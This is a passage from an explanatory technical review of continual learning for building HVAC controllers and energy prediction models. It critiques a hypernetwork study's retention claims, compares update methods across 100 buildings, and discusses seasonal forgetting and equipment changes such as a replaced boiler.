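When task 1 was repeated as task 3, the controller reached good performance within five episodes, faster than SAC without a learned model. The study presents this as strong backward transfer and reduced catastrophic forgetting.

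The policy started every stage from new random weights, so it retained nothing, and only the hypernetwork could carry knowledge from one task to the next. A controller has retained what it learned about a task if it still performs well on that task before any further training, which a policy with random weights cannot do. Relearning the task quickly does not count as retention, because the performance was lost and had to be recovered.

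Each episode had 1,344 steps. If a step lasts 15 minutes, an episode is two weeks, and five episodes would take ten weeks of a real winter. For the people in the building, a policy that had kept 90% of its original performance would be more useful on the first cold day than one that needed those ten weeks to regain all of it.

It is also unclear how much the hypernetwork remembered. The model-based controller had already learned faster than plain SAC in task 1, when the hypernetwork was new and had nothing to remember. The same advantage in task 3 could therefore come from having a learned model, whether or not it remembered earlier tasks. A better test would compare the trained hypernetwork with an untrained one in task 3, or measure the trained one's prediction errors on task 1 data before retraining it.

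The tasks were also unlikely to conflict much, because the building responded to the heat pump, fan and water pump in the same way throughout, and the model always received all three settings as inputs. One model could therefore, in principle, have been correct for every task. Moving to a different climate or building would be a harder test. Even in this easier case, performance dropped suddenly during task 2, and the study warns that hypernetworks can be unstable in training.

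### Updating models for a hundred buildings

The largest comparison of update methods concerns prediction, not control. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale comparison and demonstration of continual learning for adaptive data-driven building energy*, used two years of hourly data from 100 non-residential buildings. For each one, a small network predicted electricity use from the weather, the time and recent consumption. They compared a model that never changed with eight ways of updating it, which included:

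- *Accumulative learning*, which trains on all the data collected so far.
- *Incremental learning*, which trains only on the newest data.
- *Memory replay*, which mixes new data with a sample of old data.
- *EWC*, as in the Vanderbilt work.
- *Gradient episodic memory*, which stores some old examples and blocks updates that would increase the error on them.

EWC and gradient episodic memory reduced the average prediction error by about 14% compared with the unchanged model and by about 8% compared with accumulative learning. The improvement over accumulative learning is more surprising, because that method keeps all the old data. It may have predicted less accurately because some of that data no longer described the buildings but was still given full weight.

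Li and colleagues distinguish sudden changes, such as a machine failure, from gradual ones, such as a shift in occupants' habits, and from recurring ones, such as the seasons. They also cite an example of seasonal forgetting, in which a model trained on one spring could predict poorly the following spring because updates made from summer through winter had overwritten what it had learned. The Vanderbilt experiment stopped too early to test for this.

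These results do not carry over directly to a policy. A prediction model learns from the correct answer, which the meter records an hour later regardless of the prediction. A policy learns only from how well its own action worked, without being shown the best action, and its mistakes change the data it learns from. This difference may partly explain why EWC did well in these 100 buildings but barely helped PPO in the parking experiment.

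The results are more relevant to controllers that plan or train with a learned building model, such as Naug and colleagues' 2025 system, which applies EWC to its model. But an accurate model does not ensure that a policy trained in it retains what it learned for other seasons.

### Seasons return, but an old boiler does not

Forgetting causes harm only if the earlier conditions return, as winter does every year. A policy that forgets how to control heating each summer has to relearn it each autumn, and the energy wasted depends mainly on how long that takes. If the policy uses 20% more energy than necessary while it relearns, in a 26-week heating season with roughly even demand, one week of relearning adds about 0.8% to the season's energy use, and ten weeks add almost 8%.

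Rare, short events are a more serious problem. A heatwave might last five days, so a controller that retrains weekly may not adapt until it is over. Fast relearning helps little here. The policy needs to retain what it learned from the last heatwave, even if that was three years ago, and a three-month window of data would not include it. Keeping several years of records would be an easy way to solve this part of the problem.

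A replaced boiler is different because the old one will not return, so forgetting the old timing would improve the controller. The light office from the preheating example needs 1.9 hours to warm up with 8 kW of heating, but only about one hour with a new 12 kW boiler. A policy that trains equally on old and new records, without an input for the boiler's power, might settle on about 1.4 hours and warm the office too early every morning.

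Some changes are harder to classify. A clogged filter reduces airflow for months until someone replaces it, and then airflow returns to its earlier level. A new tenant may stay for ten years, but the old tenant's timetable could suit whoever moves in next.

Even a permanent change usually affects only part of what a controller has learned. The new boiler alters how much heat enters the office, but the walls lose heat as before, so the old records are still useful for estimating insulation and heat capacity. A developer with a heat-balance model can refit only the heating term. An ordinary policy network has no separate set of weights for the boiler, so training on the new equipment can also change how the policy responds to the weather.
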